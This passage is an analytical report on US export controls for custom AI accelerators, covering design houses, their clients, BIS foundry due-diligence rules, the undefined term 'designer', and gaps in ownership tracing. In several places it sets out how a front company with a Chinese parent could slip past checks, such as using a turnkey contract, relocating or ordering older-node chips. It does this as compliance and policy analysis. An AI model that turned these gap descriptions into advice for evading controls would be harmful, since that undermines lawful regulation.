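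All six named clients are headquartered in the United States. They are among the buyers that export regulators have least reason to worry about, although regulators may still care who rents computing power from them. The two unnamed customers could pose just as little risk, but only the companies involved and perhaps the government can check.

### Revenue, and who pays it

Broadcom is by far the largest of the five design houses. In September, Broadcom (2026) reported selling $16.7 billion of AI chips in the three months to 2 August, which was more than three times as much as a year earlier and 56 per cent of its total revenue. Millward reports that custom accelerators made up 73 per cent of AI chip sales, or about $12.2 billion, and most of the rest came from networking chips. Broadcom forecast AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion for the following quarter. For the full financial year it expected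 $58 billion, according to a summary in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

Marvell's entire revenue was $3.155 billion in the three months to 31 October, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026). Broadcom earned almost four times as much from custom accelerators alone. Marvell's data-centre revenue grew by 75 per cent in a year, but this includes optical and switching chips as well as custom ones. In August, Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, predicted "a significant acceleration" in the custom business from the second half of the financial year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell CEO pins custom silicon acceleration to second half of fiscal 2027* (2026). 中财网's *AI需求强劲驱动 Marvell Q3增长加速 定制芯片前景可期* (2026) expects custom chip revenue to double the following year. Alchip and GUC are much smaller than either American company, so a single accelerator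 project can make up a large part of their business.

Broadcom also depends on a few customers. In its filing for the quarter to 3 May 2026, it estimated that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45 per cent of revenue, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Software brought in about a third of revenue that quarter, so if all five customers mainly buy chips, they account for around two-thirds of Broadcom's chip sales. Losing one would hurt, so Broadcom has reason both to avoid trouble with regulators and to keep its largest clients happy.

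The same filing shows that a single distributor, which a count of clients and design houses would miss, bought 42 per cent of everything Broadcom sold, or about $9.3 billion. It buys only chips, so it took more than 60 per cent of Broadcom's chip sales. Sales to the distributor grew by about $5 billion in a year, which was three-quarters of the growth in Broadcom's chip revenue. Sales of chips unrelated to AI grew by only 6 per cent, so most of the increase was almost certainly in AI chips, although Broadcom does not say how many were accelerators. In at least some cases, the first buyer of a Broadcom AI chip is therefore neither the company that ordered the design nor the one that will use it.

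Financing can add another owner. On 8 June 2026 Broadcom arranged for an investor to take over contracts to buy racks of its custom accelerators and to lease the computing capacity to a customer. Broadcom guaranteed the customer's lease payments, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Broadcom does not name the customer in its filing, but this appears to be the $35 billion deal that Millward describes, which financed one gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic. If so, Google and Broadcom developed the chip, an investor owns it and Anthropic uses it. If an official asked Broadcom who its client was, it could reasonably name Google, the investor or Anthropic. Broadcom plans more than 20 gigawatts of such deals by the end of 2028 with Apollo, Blackstone and other investors.

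### More clients, and clients doing more themselves

Broadcom had three accelerator customers until September 2025, when it added a fourth, and by June 2026 it had six. The newer customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which Tan expects to run their own data centres in the long term and become hyperscalers, the very largest cloud operators.

Google, Broadcom's oldest accelerator client, now needs less from each supplier than it once did. *被抢单！ASIC市场，要变天了*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, recounts the partnership. When Google began its TPU project in 2013, it could design algorithms but had never mass-produced a chip. Google handled the architecture, while Broadcom turned it into a physical layout and used its relationship with TSMC to secure manufacturing. By 2020 Broadcom was earning $750 million a year from the work, up from $50 million in 2015.

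Google divided the work on its eighth-generation chips. 钛媒体 reports that Broadcom designed the v8t, for training models, and MediaTek designed the v8i, for inference, but MediaTek did only part of the work on the v8i. Google designed the compute die, MediaTek supplied the input/output die, and the two companies worked on the package together. MediaTek has reportedly won part of the ninth generation as well. The research firm Counterpoint forecasts that MediaTek will account for about 26 per cent of shipments of custom AI server chips by 2028.

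In September, however, Tan told investors that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the v8i, and he is a better source than 钛媒体 on what Broadcom ships. Both companies may supply a version of the chip, or the division between them may never have been as clear as 钛媒体 describes. Either way, Google now seems to have two design houses, and Tan conceded in June that he expected "some diversity of sources" for it.

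Cost is one reason for the change. 钛媒体 reports that in a turnkey deal, Broadcom also buys the HBM and adds 15 to 20 per cent to its price. Google responded by buying the memory itself. But Millward reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers. The two accounts may describe different contracts, or Broadcom may have stopped buying memory for clients as prices rose. The difference matters for tracing accelerators because a client that buys its own HBM leaves a separate record of orders with the memory maker.

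A shareholder asked MediaTek's founder, Tsai Ming-kai (蔡明介), whether Google and others would eventually do all the design work and deal with TSMC directly. Tsai called this a natural trend to some extent, but argued that getting an advanced AI chip into mass production takes skills that a client can't acquire quickly, including packaging, quality control and coordinating suppliers. He was defending his own business, but Google's record supports him so far, because it still hires design houses after more than a decade of TPUs. Google's agreement with Broadcom runs to 2031, and *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Tan expects Broadcom to ship Google tens of billions of dollars' worth of processors a year.

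These trends have different effects on the number of firms to watch. A new client adds one company. When an existing client splits its work, the number of companies may stay the same, but there is another contract to check, and each design house sees less of the whole chip. MediaTek, for example, did not design the die that does the v8i's calculations. A client that goes directly to TSMC removes the design house from the chain. Regulators would hardly worry if a company like Google did this, since it is large, American and easy to find.

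### Scarce wafers, packaging and memory

A contract with a design house does not guarantee any chips. *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who say the three companies are competing for wafers, advanced packaging, HBM and substrates (the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the machine). The supply each company secures will limit the revenue it can make from the designs it wins. DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese trade paper that published the reports by Liu and Hsiao, also reported in June that customers were waiting more than a year for chips made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

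Broadcom has used its size to secure supply ahead of other firms. In May it had $128 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for inventory, with nearly all of them falling in its next two financial years. The figure is about ten times Marvell's annualized revenue for its latest quarter, and it covers only orders that run for more than a year and that Broadcom can't cancel without a penalty. A small design house could not make commitments this large.

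Even Broadcom is short of substrates, and it plans to ease the shortage with a plant in Singapore in its 2027 financial year. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips to its main customers over two years. He has suggested that Broadcom could ship considerably more, but he worries that the customers' data centres won't be ready. Memory shortages can also delay a data centre after the processors have arrived.

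Scarcity helps enforcement in one way, because a newly registered company with no record would find it hard to get a large 3-nanometre order when established customers already wait a year. The wait would also give TSMC plenty of time to ask questions, and TSMC loses little by refusing a doubtful customer when others are waiting for the same wafers.

This protection is weaker on older processes. The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo used a 7-nanometre process several years behind the newest one. A front company can therefore get a chip that US law restricts without competing with Google and OpenAI for the latest capacity. Its order would not have to stand out either, since Sophgo's wafers were worth about 0.4 per cent of Broadcom's purchase commitments.

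### How far the counts differ

The known accelerator projects involve six to eight clients, five design houses and three foundries. Regulators who watch clients therefore have at most 1.6 times as many firms to deal with as those who watch design houses, and less than three times as many as those who watch foundries. If TSMC is the only foundry that matters in practice, the ratio of clients to foundries is at most eight to one. Including ByteDance, whose work with Broadcom is only reported, would raise that to nine to one at most.

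Designers of advanced chips, including those that don't design accelerators, outnumber the foundries they depend on by roughly ten to one. BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 names, compared with three leading foundries, and many more designers are not on the list. Counting contracts gives a similar ratio, since the pairings table contains 11 combinations of client and design house, and TSMC may make the chips for all of them.

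These small numbers cover the market that companies discuss publicly. They are reassuring about Broadcom's work for Meta, but they provide little evidence about front companies, which would not appear in an earnings call or a trade paper.

Among the known projects, seven firms supply wafers, packaging and memory, and design houses add five more, for a total of twelve, which is a manageable number to supervise. Broadcom's distributor and the investors who own its accelerators are harder to include because they neither design nor make chips, yet they may hold legal title to the chips before anyone uses them.

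## Who counts as a chip's designer under US export rules

Since January 2025, a foundry has been able to accept a chip designer's own figures for a chip's speed if the US government trusts the designer. When a client specifies an accelerator and a design house lays it out, either could claim to be the designer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define "designer" when it wrote the rule. The ambiguity matters little for the large American cloud companies' accelerators, because at least one of the two firms usually has trusted status, but it can determine whether the foundry needs a licence to deliver the chip when the client has a Chinese parent.

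### What a foundry must presume

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025, covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. Before a foundry or packager ships such a chip abroad or to another firm in the same country, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centres. Without the data-centre presumption, a foundry could clear a phone processor just by pointing out that it goes into phones.

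Only foundries and packagers have to presume this. A design house that has received the same chip classifies it by its real performance. A slow networking chip can therefore count as a restricted accelerator while TSMC holds it and as an ordinary chip once the design house has it. BIS expected the rule to matter mainly when a foundry ships to a chip designer or a packager, and it excluded items that it already classifies as computers.

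### Three ways to clear a chip

A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must meet every licence requirement that applies to a 3A090.a chip. BIS accepts three kinds of evidence against it:

- **The designer's figures.** An approved or authorised designer gives the foundry a data sheet, or some other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that the chip is outside 3A090.a.
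- **The foundry's count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and states that the finished package has fewer transistors than the limit.
- **An approved packager's count.** One of the packagers on BIS's list packages the chip and makes the same statement.

The limit for both counts depends on when the chip ships and whether the package contains HBM.

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
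|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no separate figure |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS presumably meant the limit of 35 billion transistors to last through 2028, but it wrote only "completed in 2027". A cautious foundry would go back to the 30 billion limit for 2028.

The count includes the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the package. The simplest way to estimate it is to multiply each die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 100 million, a die reaches an estimated 30 billion at 300 mm². BIS acknowledges that this method can greatly overstate the count, so in close cases the foundry may instead use standard verification software to count the transistors in the design file.

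Counting transistors helps with small chips but not with large, slow ones. A data-centre chip with HBM, a peak speed of 140 teraflops at 16 bits and a die of 800 mm² is outside 3A090. But on the same process it would have about 80 billion transistors by the simple estimate, so only a trusted designer can clear it unless the count in its design file is below 30 billion.

The designer's status can matter even when a chip does fall under 3A090.a and no evidence can clear it. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) licence exception lets companies send controlled chips to one another for development, production or storage without a licence. The recipient must be a private company that is not located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent there. In January 2025, BIS restricted the exception so that it covers 3A090.a chips only if they come from approved or authorised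 designers. A foundry that wants to send controlled accelerator dies to an outside packager may therefore need to know the designer's status.

### Approved designers

An approved designer is a company on a list that BIS publishes in the export regulations. The End-User Review Committee, which includes several government agencies, decides which companies are listed. A company cannot be listed if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so.

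An applicant must describe its ownership, its subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military organisation. It must also list the advanced logic chips it expects to work on, with their performance and any end uses it knows of, and agree to let US officials inspect its premises. It must tell the committee about any material change, even after approval. BIS can suspend or revoke the status. A company it turns down faces no new licence requirement and may apply again.

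The first list included MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell, but not Alchip or GUC. It also included the clients Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Authorised designers

Authorised status is temporary and does not require BIS's approval. Until 31 December 2026, a designer has it if it meets these conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which largely consist of US allies and other members of international export-control agreements.
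- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters there.
- It has agreed to give the foundry the information that the foundry must report to BIS.

BIS chose these places because it thought companies there were less likely to lie to a foundry. Designers there also accounted for the vast majority of the foundries' revenue, so most orders could continue without a licence while BIS learned who was placing them. Alchip and GUC are headquartered in Taiwan, so for now they qualify for authorised status if they meet the other conditions.

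After 31 December, a designer must also have applied to become an approved designer, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies. The original date was 13 April 2026. Less than a week before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed it to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers to the original list of 33. Neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a new date or a different limit, so the December date and the 180 days appear to still apply.

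A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 would keep its authorised status until 29 June 2027. If BIS has not approved it by then, the foundry can no longer rely on the designer's figures. Companies that applied earlier could be worse off, because the 180 days run from the application. On a literal reading, a company that applied before July 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status at the start of 2027, though BIS may not have intended this.

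It is also unclear how the rules treat companies that apply after 31 December. BIS gave that date as the deadline in its April notice, but the regulation itself contains no closing date. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, writing when the deadline was still in April, interpreted the regulation as authorising any designer that has applied within the past 180 days. If that is right, a design house founded in 2027 could apply and get six months of trusted status before BIS decided on its application, whereas under the April notice it would have to wait for approval.

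### Doubts about enforcement after May 2025

For about 18 months, it was uncertain when a foundry needed a licence for a chip that it had to presume was controlled. This uncertainty came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS filed in the same week as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. BIS applied the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement to chips that a foundry could not clear.

In February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how the two fitted together. Chips under the foundries' presumption had needed a licence for every destination since 31 January. Other 3A090.a chips still needed one only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied.

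A foundry could have argued either that the worldwide licence requirement applied or that it did not. The requirement had its own start date and came from a rule that BIS had not abandoned, and BIS was still treating that rule as in effect when it extended the deadline for designers in April 2026. But the extension concerned only which designers BIS would trust, and the paragraph that required the licence was part of the rule that BIS had dropped. In August 2026, Moolenaar asked BIS to close this gap. The licence requirement for shipments to China was never in doubt, because the requirement for D:5 countries was older than either rule.

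### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule replaced the worldwide requirement with a list of destinations. For designers located or ultimately owned in those destinations, it also ended the use of transistor counts, as 이 reported, and left only a trusted designer's figures.

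Companies with a Chinese parent cannot be approved or authorised, so they have no way left to clear a chip. A Singapore company without such a parent can still apply for approval.

| Location of the designer or its ultimate parent | Accepted evidence before 19 November 2026 | Accepted evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| China or another D:5 country | Foundry's or packager's count | None |
| Another D:1 or D:4 country, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Either count, or the figures of a trusted designer | The figures of a trusted designer |
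| Taiwan, or an allied country outside those groups | Either count, or the figures of a trusted designer | No change |

The loss of the counts changes very little for large accelerators. They have HBM and more than 30 billion transistors, so they could not pass a count even before November. The change mainly affects smaller chips, including the small dies that a front company might order.

A front company could respond by moving to a country not on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This would always happen after the front company had moved. If the company also hid its Chinese owner, a foundry could still accept a transistor count for the company's chips.

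The presumption also has less effect in some places now that the worldwide requirement has ended. A foundry in Taiwan may have to treat a die as a 3A090.a chip, but it does not appear to need a licence to pass the die to another Taiwanese company unless the order is for a restricted party. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the separate worldwide requirement that Moolenaar had suggested.

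Most of the rule concerns data centres and affects design houses that sell finished accelerators. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent accelerators abroad that it could not buy. BIS now limits such rentals but exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also expects chip exporters and foreign foundries to check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

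### Whether the designer is the client or the design house

In January 2025, BIS added five definitions to the regulations, including one for foundries ("front-end fabricators") and one for packagers. It added none for designers, although a designer's status can determine whether a foundry may ship. The April extension does not define the term either, and BIS's summary of the November rule refers to "chip designers" without defining them. The only guide is BIS's use of the word elsewhere, which is inconsistent.

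In several places, the rules seem to treat the foundry's customer as the designer. The foundry has to report how many controlled chips it sold to the designer each quarter, and BIS explained that it wanted to stop foundries' customers from misrepresenting their designs. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the concern in the same way, saying that designers had misled the fabricators they hired. If BIS does mean the foundry's customer, who counts as the designer depends on the contract. The design house is the designer in a turnkey deal, but the client is the designer in a design-only deal, even if the design house did all the engineering.

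The conditions for approval suggest that engineering matters too. BIS excludes companies that have no experience designing, packaging or testing chips and no credible plans to start, because they cannot vouch for the performance of chips they have not worked on. A client that writes a specification and leaves the rest to a design house would be in much the same position, but Broadcom, which turns specifications into working chips, clearly would not.

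Some evidence also supports treating the client as the designer. The first list of approved designers included Boeing and Honeywell, whose main business is not chips, as well as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. When BIS considers an application, it looks at how well the company can prevent "the misuse and diversion of computing resources", a test better suited to a company that runs data centres than to one that lays out circuits. But all these companies may employ their own chip engineers, so the list shows only that a client can be a designer, not that it still is one when it hires Broadcom.

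The form for the foundry's quarterly report is also ambiguous evidence. The foundry must name the authorised designer that bought the chips and, separately, the designer of each chip. The second entry would be unnecessary if the two were always the same company. BIS may have expected some designers to order chips that another company had designed, or it may have asked for the same information twice.

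I would not put much weight on small differences in wording, because BIS drafted parts of the rule carelessly.

In its explanation, BIS wrote that a foundry without a trusted designer's figures must presume a chip is controlled if the package exceeds the transistor limit. The regulation has "below" where it should have "above", so a foundry that followed it literally would restrict small chips. BIS reprinted the mistake in February 2025 when it corrected another part of the same entry.

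In a turnkey deal, the design house best fits BIS's language because it has engineered the chips, buys them and can vouch for them. Design-only deals are harder to classify because one company buys the chips and another knows them best. Joint projects such as Google's v8i are also harder, because each die might have its own designer. A foundry that is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and companies can ask for a definition of "designer" in comments on the November rule, due by 19 January 2027.

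The client is named in nine of the known pairings of a design house and a client. In six of them, the first approved list covers both the design house and the company behind the chip, if Google counts as the company behind the TPUs that Anthropic uses. Who counts as the designer matters in the other three. Broadcom was on the list and OpenAI was not, so OpenAI's chip has an approved designer only if Broadcom is the designer. In Alchip's reported work for Amazon and GUC's for Microsoft, only the clients were on the list, so those chips have an approved designer only if the client counts as the designer. All nine pairings include at least one approved company, so these clients have little reason to press BIS to clarify who the designer is.

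### Three orders under the rule

Three hypothetical orders show when it matters who counts as the designer. In each, the client has a turnkey contract, and TSMC makes and packages the chip in Taiwan. The chip is small and runs AI models. It has a TPP of 1,200, 20 billion transistors and no HBM, so its actual performance puts it outside 3A090. The table shows whether TSMC can overcome the presumption for each order.

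| Order | If the design house is the designer | If the client is the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for a US AI lab | Yes, before and after 19 November | Yes, before and after |
| A Taiwanese design house, for a US cloud company | Yes, before and after | Yes, before and after |
| The same design house, for a Singapore client with a Chinese parent | Yes, before and after | Yes before, no since |

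Broadcom is an approved designer, so TSMC can rely on its data sheet. If the US lab is the designer and has no trusted status, TSMC can count the transistors instead. The November rule kept this option for American designers.

If the lab orders a large accelerator with a TPP of 5,120, the chip falls under 3A090.a regardless of who designed it. TSMC needs no export licence to send the finished accelerators from Taiwan to a data centre in the United States, because this is neither an export from the United States nor a shipment between two foreign countries. The designer could matter if an outside company does some of the packaging. Before November, TSMC formally needed a licence or an exception to transfer the dies even to another company in Taiwan, and Broadcom's approval allowed it to use ACM. Now the issue arises mainly if the packager is in a listed country such as Malaysia. BIS kept ACM,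 so Broadcom's status should still help there if the January 2025 conditions still apply.

**The Taiwanese design house and the US cloud company.** The design house is authorised but not approved. TSMC can accept its figures until 31 December 2026, and after that only if the design house has applied for approval. If it applies on 31 December and BIS has not decided by 29 June 2027, TSMC can still clear the small chip by counting its transistors.

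A large, slow chip would be more of a problem, because TSMC would have no acceptable figures for it. If the cloud company is an approved designer, as Amazon and Microsoft are, it could supply the figures itself, provided BIS accepts it as the designer. The consequences would also depend on where the chips go. TSMC could probably still deliver them to the design house in Taiwan without a licence, and the design house could then classify them by their real performance. If TSMC shipped them directly to the cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, it would have to treat them as 3A090.a chips and would need a licence or the exemption for American companies.

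If the Singapore client orders the large accelerator, with a TPP of 5,120, from the Taiwanese design house, a licence is required both before and after 19 November because the client has a Chinese parent, regardless of who designed the chip. In its November rule, BIS described this requirement as an existing one.

Whether TSMC needs a licence for the small chip depends on who counts as its designer. If the design house does, TSMC can use the design house's figures or its own transistor count, and the November rule makes no difference. If the client does, TSMC could never rely on the client's figures, but until November it could count the transistors itself. Now it must treat the chip as a 3A090.a accelerator for a company with a Chinese parent and apply for a licence. Because the chip itself is still outside 3A090, once TSMC had its licence and delivered the chip, the design house could send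 it on to Singapore without a licence, unless another restriction applied, such as an Entity List entry.

A large, slow accelerator for the same client would have raised the question of who counts as the designer even before November. It has too many transistors to qualify on transistor count, so TSMC needs figures from a trusted designer. The Taiwanese design house can supply them as long as it keeps its trusted status, but the client never could. A company with a Chinese parent therefore has good reason to choose a turnkey contract and let the design house act as the designer.

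TSMC might not notice the parent in that case. The questionnaire it fills in for an authorised designer covers the designer's parents, subsidiaries and ultimate owners. For other companies involved in the order, it covers only whether they are located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and a company based in Singapore is not. BIS now expects foundries to look into their customers' ownership, but TSMC's customer in a turnkey deal is the Taiwanese design house. The design house deals directly with the client, so it has a better chance than TSMC of finding out who owns the client.

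## What design houses, foundries and packagers can see of a chip and its owner

Export controls work only if someone other than the client knows how fast a chip is and who will own it, because the client may have a reason to lie. Design houses, foundries and packagers each learn some of this through their work. A design house that does the whole job knows far more about the chip's speed than the other two, but only somewhat more about its ownership.

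### What a foundry can tell about speed

A foundry can misjudge a chip it makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave three reasons in January 2025: the contract may bar the foundry from analysing the design file, the file is a poor guide to the chip's speed, and another firm may do the packaging.

The file is a poor guide to a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which depends partly on clock speed. Suppose a chip has 160,000 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit numbers, each completing one operation per clock cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz, the chip performs 240 trillion multiply-accumulates a second and has a TPP of 3,840 (2 × 240 × 8). At 1.875 gigahertz, it has a TPP of 4,800, which puts it in 3A090.a whatever its density. The foundry could receive the same file of shapes in both cases. To work out the TPP, an engineer would have to recognise the units among billions of shapes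 and would still need to know the clock speed.

The contractual bar is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove. Customers are already queuing for TSMC's newest processes, so it could insist on a right to examine their files. Customers would object that the files are among their most valuable secrets and that TSMC also works for their competitors.

A foundry that packages the chip itself has a reliable transistor count, but BIS noted that the chip's speed can remain uncertain even then. An outside packager sees how many dies go into the package and whether there is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, but it needs technical details from the foundry to estimate the number of transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that a firm that only tests chips cannot confirm the count, although BIS lets testing firms apply for approved status.

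### What a design house learns from its work

BIS has published much less about what design houses know. Most of it has to be inferred from the work.

A design house that does the physical layout must get the chip's intended clock speed from the client, because its engineers have to place the circuits so that signals arrive in time at that speed. They also have the full list of components, where they would easily notice 160,000 identical arithmetic units. If the design house also integrates the memory, it knows how many stacks of HBM the accelerator will use and what else goes into the package. It can then calculate TPP and performance density for the finished product.

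A design house learns less about a chip when it is hired for only part of the work. If the client supplies its arithmetic circuits as a finished "hard" block, the design house needs to know little beyond the block's size, power needs and connections. The client can also hire it for a single die, as Google reportedly did with MediaTek on the TPU v8i. If that die is below the performance limits, the design house may not know that the client plans to exceed them by packaging several dies together. High-speed links for connecting to other dies would be a clue, but the design house would have to ask how the client planned to use them.

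The table shows what each firm would usually know without a special investigation.

| Information | Design house, whole chip | Design house, one die | Foundry | Packager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arithmetic units | Yes | Yes, unless they are in a finished block | No | No |
| Intended clock speed | Yes | Usually | Only from the customer | Only from the customer or from tests |
| Die area | Yes | For its own die | Yes | Yes |
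| Approximate transistor count | Yes | For its own die | Yes, for the dies it makes | With the foundry's help |
| Dies and HBM in the package | Yes | Only from the client | If it does the packaging | Yes |

A design house knows the chip's speed but may not report it honestly, because it may want the order as much as the client does. This is why BIS asks who the designer is before it lets a foundry rely on the designer's figures.

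### Red flags for foundries

A red flag is a sign that an order may break the rules. A foundry that notices one has to investigate the chip's use, user or destination. If the foundry can't resolve the doubt, BIS expects it to ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

One of these signs concerns the design itself. In August of that year, BIS (2022) warned foundries to be suspicious if a new customer sends a design similar to one they have received from a company on the Entity List, and suggested that they compare new design files with the ones they already hold. This could expose a front company without anyone working out how fast the chip is, but only if the foundry has previously received designs from the listed company and its contracts allow the comparison.

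The transistor-count red flag of October 2023 was easier to check, but it missed smaller chips.

The Sophgo affair, in which dies from TSMC reached Huawei, showed that foundries could not rely on a customer's word alone. Lin and Harithas wrote in their CSIS analysis that foundries had found it very hard to detect false claims about performance.

### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

When a foundry makes controlled chips for an authorised designer, it must fill in BIS's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions. Every "yes" is a warning sign, and the foundry must note how it resolved it. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag, which the foundry must investigate further before going ahead.

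Seven questions test whether the designer is a real business. For example, the foundry checks whether the designer has a website, whether its phone number matches the country of its address, and whether public records contradict what it says about its size. Another three involve the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties. One of these covers senior managers and leading engineers, which could reveal a new company run by people from a restricted one. The other 11 cover the designer's corporate group, the other parties to the order and the transaction itself.

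Most of the questions are about the designer, and none is about the speed of the chip. If a client orders through an established Taiwanese design house, the foundry will find a real address, a working website and plausible company records for the design house, whoever the client is. The foundry would also find it hard to judge whether an order is too large for the designer, because the size of a turnkey order depends on the client's needs.

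Some of the questions the foundry must answer could still help identify the client. The foundry has to check where the other parties to the order are based, and say whether the designer has refused to answer questions about end users and whether an unrelated company in a third country is paying. A client with an address in Singapore and a bank account in its own name would raise none of these warnings if the design house answered the foundry's questions in good faith.

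The foundry collects the information from the designer and sends it to BIS with the completed form in a quarterly report. BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”* calls for product names and also covers chips that the foundry only presumes to be controlled. The regulation does not require the foundry to name the firm that will use the chips.

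The reports arrive too late to stop a shipment. A foundry that sold a chip on 1 November 2026 would have until 2 March 2027 to report it, 30 days after the reporting quarter ends on 31 January. The reports are more useful for spotting patterns, such as a small designer whose orders suddenly grow.

Foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, so BIS gets no quarterly reports on Broadcom's or Marvell's orders. It should get reports on sales of controlled chips to Alchip and GUC while they are authorised but not yet approved. The exemption makes sense if BIS already trusts the companies it approves, but it leaves the largest design houses' clients out of the reports. The reports will also cover fewer companies as BIS approves more designers and others lose their temporary authorised status.

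### Why a client's parent can be hard to trace

A design house works with its client for months or years, so it can notice things that never appear on a wafer order. If the client's engineers can't explain what the chip is for, or have to refer every technical decision to another company, the client may be buying for somebody else. The design house also sees who pays the engineering fee, often long before anyone orders wafers.

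None of this proves who owns the client. Many countries' company registers don't list a company's beneficial owner, and a chain of holding companies can run through several countries. Owners can also change during the chip's design. Finding out who owns the client usually requires the client's cooperation, and a design house may have to rely on a written assurance, as Alchip did with Phytium.

The law increasingly expects sellers to find out who owns or controls their clients. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters of advanced chips to examine the corporate structure and headquarters of their customers and end users. The ownership checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in November go beyond parent companies, since an individual investor can also own or control a client.

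Even a perfect check at the time of sale can't show where the chips will be a year later. Lin and Harithas note that exporters generally can't see whether a customer has passed its chips on. According to Morrison Foerster, the seller's obligations under the new data-centre control depend on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If the data centre later provides too much computing power to Chinese companies, whoever then holds the chips may need a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

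### What the suspended affiliates rule leaves uncovered

The Entity List normally applies only to the companies named on it. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) would have extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies. The owners' stakes are added together, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains. A client owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would therefore be restricted.

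*Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New “50 Percent Rule”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes BIS as saying that the rule also gave sellers "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of its customer but couldn't establish how much, it had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that BIS set out what checks it expected when listed companies owned less than half.

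The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended all this until 10 January 2027.

The licence requirement for accelerators going to companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country covers part of the gap. It applies whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), and neither the suspension nor the end of the AI Diffusion Rule removed it.

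The remaining gap mainly concerns slower chips and owners outside China. In the examples below, a design house sells finished chips to an unlisted client in Taiwan. The listed owners are subject to the broader foreign direct product rule, which has no minimum speed, and no other restriction applies.

| Owner of the client | 3A090 accelerator, now | Slower chip, now | Either chip, if the affiliates rule returns |
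|---|---|---|---|
| A listed Chinese company, 100% | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Two listed Chinese companies, 30% and 25% | Unclear, as there may be no single ultimate parent | No licence | Licence |
| A listed Singapore company, 100% | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| A listed Chinese company, 40%, and a Taiwanese company, 60% | Probably no licence | No licence | No automatic requirement, but more checks |

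A design house may not knowingly supply a listed company through a client that the company owns. BIS told foundries in 2022 that they must refuse an order or apply for a licence if they know a listed company is using a third party to hide its involvement. But it is hard to prove what a design house knew, and without the affiliates rule, the design house can more easily say that it saw a separate company and had no reason to think the chips were for the owner.

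Design takes so long that the suspension offers little security to a design house taking on a new client. If it signs a contract in December 2026, it will probably deliver the chips long after 10 January. When the affiliates rule took effect in 2025, its savings clause covered only goods already on their way to port, according to DLA Piper, so it would not have protected a half-finished design. A careful design house would check ownership against the 50 per cent test now, even though it doesn't legally have to.

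### Incentives to ask questions, and to avoid them

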